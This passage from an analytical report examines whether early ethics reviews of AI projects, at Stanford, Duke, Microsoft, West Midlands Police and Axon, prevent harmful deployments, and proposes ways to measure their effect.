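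By contrast, owners abandoned some other algorithms within hours of the harm being discovered. Johnson and colleagues relied on public documents, and they suspect that pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts also influenced some decisions. They looked only at systems that people considered harmful, so a project that ended because its budget ran out would not appear in their study.

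An organization can also revive a system it dropped, or keep using it elsewhere. Chappidi and Singh excluded several cases for this reason. In one, Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept using them in Pittsburgh. In another, Malta halted a video surveillance program, then appointed a new board for it years later. Many of the practitioners they surveyed expected their organizations to return to the abandoned project, for instance once staff had more time. A count of refusals will therefore overstate the harm prevented unless someone checks a few years later what happened to each idea.

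### What reviewers report about their own decisions

Some organizations publish figures on their reviews. In every row of this table, the figures come from the organization that runs the review:

| Review | Reviewed | Changed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, first year | 41 proposals | 16 teams had to respond to criticism | None |
| The same review, by November 2024 | Over 160 proposals | No count | No count |
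| Stanford Health Care | 6 uses | No count | 4 had not advanced |
| Duke Health | 52 models under management | No count | No count |
| Microsoft's sensitive-uses reviews, 2019–2023 | Over 900 submissions | No count | No count |

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is the most thoroughly documented early review. It covers risks to society, which the boards that protect research participants usually leave out (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). Researchers who apply for a grant from Stanford's main AI institute must submit a short statement of their project's risks and how they will reduce them. The institute first picks the proposals it wants to fund, based on merit. At least two academics from different fields then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must respond. The institute releases no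 money until the process is complete, though it keeps the final say on funding.

In the first year, the panel required a response from the teams behind all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones. Three of those ten teams had to respond more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

A refusal rate of zero could mean that every project was fixable, or that professors were reluctant to block their colleagues' grants. Panel members disagreed about how readily they should recommend rejection. They may also never have seen some of the worst ideas, because the institute had already screened the proposals for merit and researchers knew that a review was coming. The changes that teams made are therefore more informative than the refusal rate.

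In one of the three projects that Bernstein and colleagues describe, a large team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers, and that a tutor trained to keep students engaged for a long time might focus on those who were unlikely to drop out anyway. The team committed to design the tutor for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups of students, and work with experts on educational equity. These commitments affect how the system works, and the team made them before it had the money to build anything.

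Another team planned a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. When pressed for specific design features, the researchers wrote mostly about protecting their data. They then promised to explain the design's privacy features, and why these matter, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. The promise commits the researchers, but it is unlikely to bind an employer who buys a similar sensor from somebody else.

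The third team wanted to analyse satellite images for environmental purposes and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance. The panel pointed out that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but did not ask the team to reply.

Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and heard from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports a wide margin of error, from 37% to 77%. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't respond, the share would be about 38%. The survey left out the six large projects, all of which had to respond to criticism, so the share across all projects could also be higher.

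This is the best published figure on whether an early AI review changes designs, and it is encouraging, but "influenced" could mean anything from adding a test to changing a project's purpose. Researchers who have just received a grant may also rate the review favorably because they had to pass it to get the money, and a few said they had applied partly because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues designed the review themselves, although outsiders conducted the interviews. They had no comparison group and no record of the researchers' earlier views on ethics.

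Stanford's total has since grown to over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to a submission to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Staff classify the risks and safeguards in every proposal, and they found a risk of bias in 80% of the institute's projects and of deliberate misuse in 61%. They could presumably use the same records to count how many teams changed their plans, but the submission gives only examples. In one, researchers realized that software for predicting whether a chemical is toxic could help someone design a poison. The panel asked for stronger safeguards, and the case led it to develop guidance on misuse for other biomedical projects.

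### Why a hospital says no

Stanford's hospitals are closer to an ordinary organization deciding whether to buy or build a system. Stanford Health Care requires an assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first six assessments. The first stage can begin before a model is trained, though most of the six proposals involved an existing model. Staff simulate how useful the system would be given the number of people available to act on its output, estimate its finances, and interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical problems. A committee of senior leaders then decides on the proposal.

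Two of the six advanced, a tool to find patients with narrowed arteries in their legs and one to improve medical records and billing codes. Callahan and colleagues explain why three of the others had not. A tool to spot heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year, too few to justify the cost. A plan to keep cancer patients out of the emergency department needed full-time nurses for about 700 patients. A sepsis detector would have missed enough cases to cancel out much of its financial benefit. Callahan and colleagues don't explain why the last tool, which looks for calcium in heart arteries, had not advanced.

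All the stated reasons are about cost and scale. The assessors found ethical concerns in all six proposals, including the two that advanced. The billing tool, for example, could raise what patients pay. Finances were a better guide to which proposals advanced. Two of the three that could pay for themselves did, but none of the three that needed outside money did. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the result matches the practitioner survey.

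Refusing a proposal doesn't always prevent harm. If the heart attack tool worked, refusing it may have left some of those 150 patients waiting longer for treatment. The hospital may still have been right to refuse it, because the money could do more good elsewhere, but that would be a benefit of good budgeting and shouldn't be counted as a benefit of early review.

The ethics team interviews eight to ten people about each tool and aims to finish within 30 days. It says it influences some decisions. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* says, "Sometimes, we also help the organization say no", either because the risks outweigh the benefits or because the benefits are too small, but it doesn't say how many times this has happened. Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* credits patients with reshaping decisions about, for example, missed diagnoses and overnight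 blood draws, but it doesn't give a count either.

Duke University's hospitals have a larger program. Staff must register every algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple formulas that doctors have agreed on, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. In 2022 Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and Goldstein reported that the program was managing 52 models. That count includes only models still in the program, so it doesn't show how many submissions were dropped.

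Microsoft's figure has a similar weakness. Its staff must refer a project for extra review if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report put the total at over 900 submissions since 2019. The company has described individual refusals, but outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses. In 2019, for example, its president, Brad Smith, said it had declined to supply face recognition to a Californian police agency that wanted to scan everyone its officers pulled over.

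### Two boards that advise on police technology

West Midlands Police has had an ethics committee for its data projects since 2019. The committee can only advise, but it publishes its papers, so outsiders can see what it objected to. In 2020 it considered a system meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. The developers had claimed an accuracy of up to 75%, but the figure fell below 20% after they found a coding error, Wired UK reported that August. The committee unanimously rejected the system, and the police never used it in operations.

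The committee reviewed the system before deployment, but well after the proposal stage. It already had a test result showing that the system was wrong four times out of five, and the force would probably have stopped on learning this without being told to. The publicity may have been more valuable, since other forces could learn from a failure that would normally have stayed private.

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups of people. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. This is among the clearest evidence that an outside board can stop a product early, because Axon gave up a possible product and publicly explained its decision.

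The board had less success in 2022. It voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. But weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop mass shootings. It paused the project within days, amid heavy criticism, and nine board members resigned.

The decision on face recognition did not last either. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called this early-stage research. The board's former chair, Barry Friedman, worried that the company was proceeding without enough public debate or outside testing. The 2019 advice therefore held for about six years. That delay was worthwhile if the technology became more accurate in the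 meantime, but it would have been too optimistic in 2020 to record the case as a harm permanently prevented.

### Counting the harm that review averts

The number that matters is how many harmful deployments early review prevents that nothing else would have prevented. It can be written as

harmful deployments averted = *N* × *h* × *d* × (1 − *c*)

*N* is the number of proposals, and *h* is the share that would do serious harm if deployed. *d* is the share of those harmful proposals that the review stops or repairs, and *c* is the share of the stopped or repaired proposals that later checks, such as testing or a pilot, would have caught anyway.

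Suppose an organization reviews 200 proposals, of which ten (5%) would be harmful. If reviewers stop or repair four of those ten (40%), and later checks would have caught half of the four anyway, early review has prevented two harmful deployments.

The number of harmful deployments that early review averts depends heavily on the later checks. If those checks would have caught 90% of the same systems, the review averts 0.4 harmful deployments, and if they would have caught 10%, it averts 3.6. An organization with poor testing therefore has more to gain from early review, provided its early reviewers are better than its testers. Amsterdam had good later checks, since its pilot was enough to stop the full launch of Smart Check.

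None of the organizations in the table publishes enough to fill in the formula. All except Duke report *N*; Duke's figure of 52 models counts only those it still manages. Stanford's research panel also reports how many teams had to respond, but nobody has measured *h*, *d* or *c*. A high number of changes can't substitute for *d*, because reviewers may mostly improve projects that would never have hurt anyone.

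The formula also leaves out the useful systems that a review blocks or delays. If reviewers wrongly object to one in five of the 190 sound proposals, they will hold up 38 of them to prevent two harmful deployments. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the two would have done and how long the 38 are delayed. For example, preventing one Robodebt might justify delaying 38 scheduling tools. The formula also omits deterrence. If the prospect of review stops staff from submitting a bad idea, *N* falls and the review looks less useful than it is.

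Suppose 5% of systems deployed without an early review cause serious harm, compared with 4% of similar systems that had one. Researchers comparing 200 of each should expect ten harmful systems in the unreviewed group and eight in the reviewed group. Chance alone would often produce a bigger gap than that, and in roughly a quarter of such studies the reviewed group would have more harmful systems.

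The standard formula for the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With 1.96, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist is at most 5%, and with 0.84, the chance of detecting a real one is 80%. For *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.04, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001, or roughly 6,700 deployments in each group. The US government listed only 3,611 AI uses in 2025, and Stanford's research panel took about five years to review 160 proposals.

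Later checks would lower the rate of harmful deployments both with and without early review. If those checks caught half of all harmful systems, the rates would be 1.5% with early review and 2.5% without it, and researchers would need about 3,100 deployments in each group to detect the difference. They would need fewer if they studied only high-risk proposals. If 20% of the unreviewed systems were harmful and early review reduced that to 16%, they would need about 1,400 in each group. That is still a lot, but several governments could reach that number together.

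Counting people harmed instead of counting systems would give researchers only a little more evidence about reviews. A flawed tool that sorts 10,000 claims makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so those claims are mostly evidence about that one tool.

### The same problem in medical research

Universities have faced this difficulty for decades with the committees that approve research on people, known in the United States as institutional review boards. The boards grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Like Stanford's panel, they often send proposals back with comments and rarely reject them.

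*Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), a paper on the ethics of paying people online to label language data, reports that glaring ethical lapses have been rare since 1974, but that the effectiveness of institutional review boards is hard to assess and critics complain that they burden low-risk social science. The boards may well deserve some credit for the change. But lawsuits, medical training, the press and public attitudes to consent also changed over the same period, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from those of the boards.

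Nearly every American university applies the rules, so there is also no obvious group of unreviewed studies to compare with reviewed ones. In 2023, about half a century after the system began, GAO was still recommending that federal health officials find ways to measure whether the boards protect people.

If early AI review becomes universal before anyone measures its effects, it could end up in the same position. A comparison group is easiest to find while some organizations or projects are not yet covered.

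### Studies that organizations could run now

Australia's current timetable offers an opportunity to compare early and later reviews. Federal agencies have until December 2026 to start assessing new AI use cases and until April 2027 for existing ones. For a while, the same agencies will be assessing some systems at the design stage and others that are already running, under the same policy. Researchers could record whether each assessment changed the system's purpose, safeguards or settings, or changed nothing.

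If supporters of early review are right, assessments at the design stage should change a system's purpose much more often than assessments of running systems. A study comparing the two would need far fewer cases than a study of serious harm, because changes are more common. If 40% of early assessments and 20% of late ones led to a substantial change, about 80 of each would be enough to detect the difference.

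The two groups would not be perfectly comparable. Existing systems have been in use for a while, so the worst may already be gone, and new proposals probably include more generative AI and more agents. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing similar tools within the same agency. They could also compare projects that began shortly before the December date with those that began shortly after, since these should be much alike, but they would first have to check whether agencies had rushed proposals through in November to avoid the new rule. Both comparisons require someone to save the original proposals now, because staff often overwrite them as a project develops.

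A department with too few reviewers could run a stronger test by choosing at random which medium-risk proposals get a full early review. Half would get one, and the rest would get only triage and the usual checks before launch. This is fair if the department couldn't review them all anyway. Every high-risk proposal would still get a full review. People who don't know which proposals had a full review would then compare the first version of each with the final one. The researchers would have to follow every proposal, including the refused ones, because comparing only finished systems would miss the projects that reviewers stopped.

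Refused projects are the hardest to learn from, but hospitals could test some of the models they refuse. Before a launch, Stanford Health Care can run a model on real patients' data without showing anyone the output, which it calls a silent deployment. It could do the same with a sample of refused models, or run them on old records. If most were accurate and fair, the reviewers would be turning away good tools. If many made dangerous mistakes, the hospital would have its first estimate of how much harm its refusals prevent. The test would not work for proposals without a built model.

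Organizations that refuse a commercial product could track what happens at those that buy it. If one county turns down a fraud detector and its neighbour installs it, the neighbour's appeals and reversed decisions are a rough guide to what the first county avoided. A single pair would be weak evidence, because the counties may differ in other ways, such as how carefully staff check the alerts.

The easiest study would use records that Stanford's research panel already has. Teams put their commitments in writing, and the panel planned from the start to revisit each project in the researcher's annual report to the funder. Someone could go through the first 41 projects and count how many commitments the teams kept. For the AI tutor, that would mean checking whether the finished version is designed for use with a teacher in the room.
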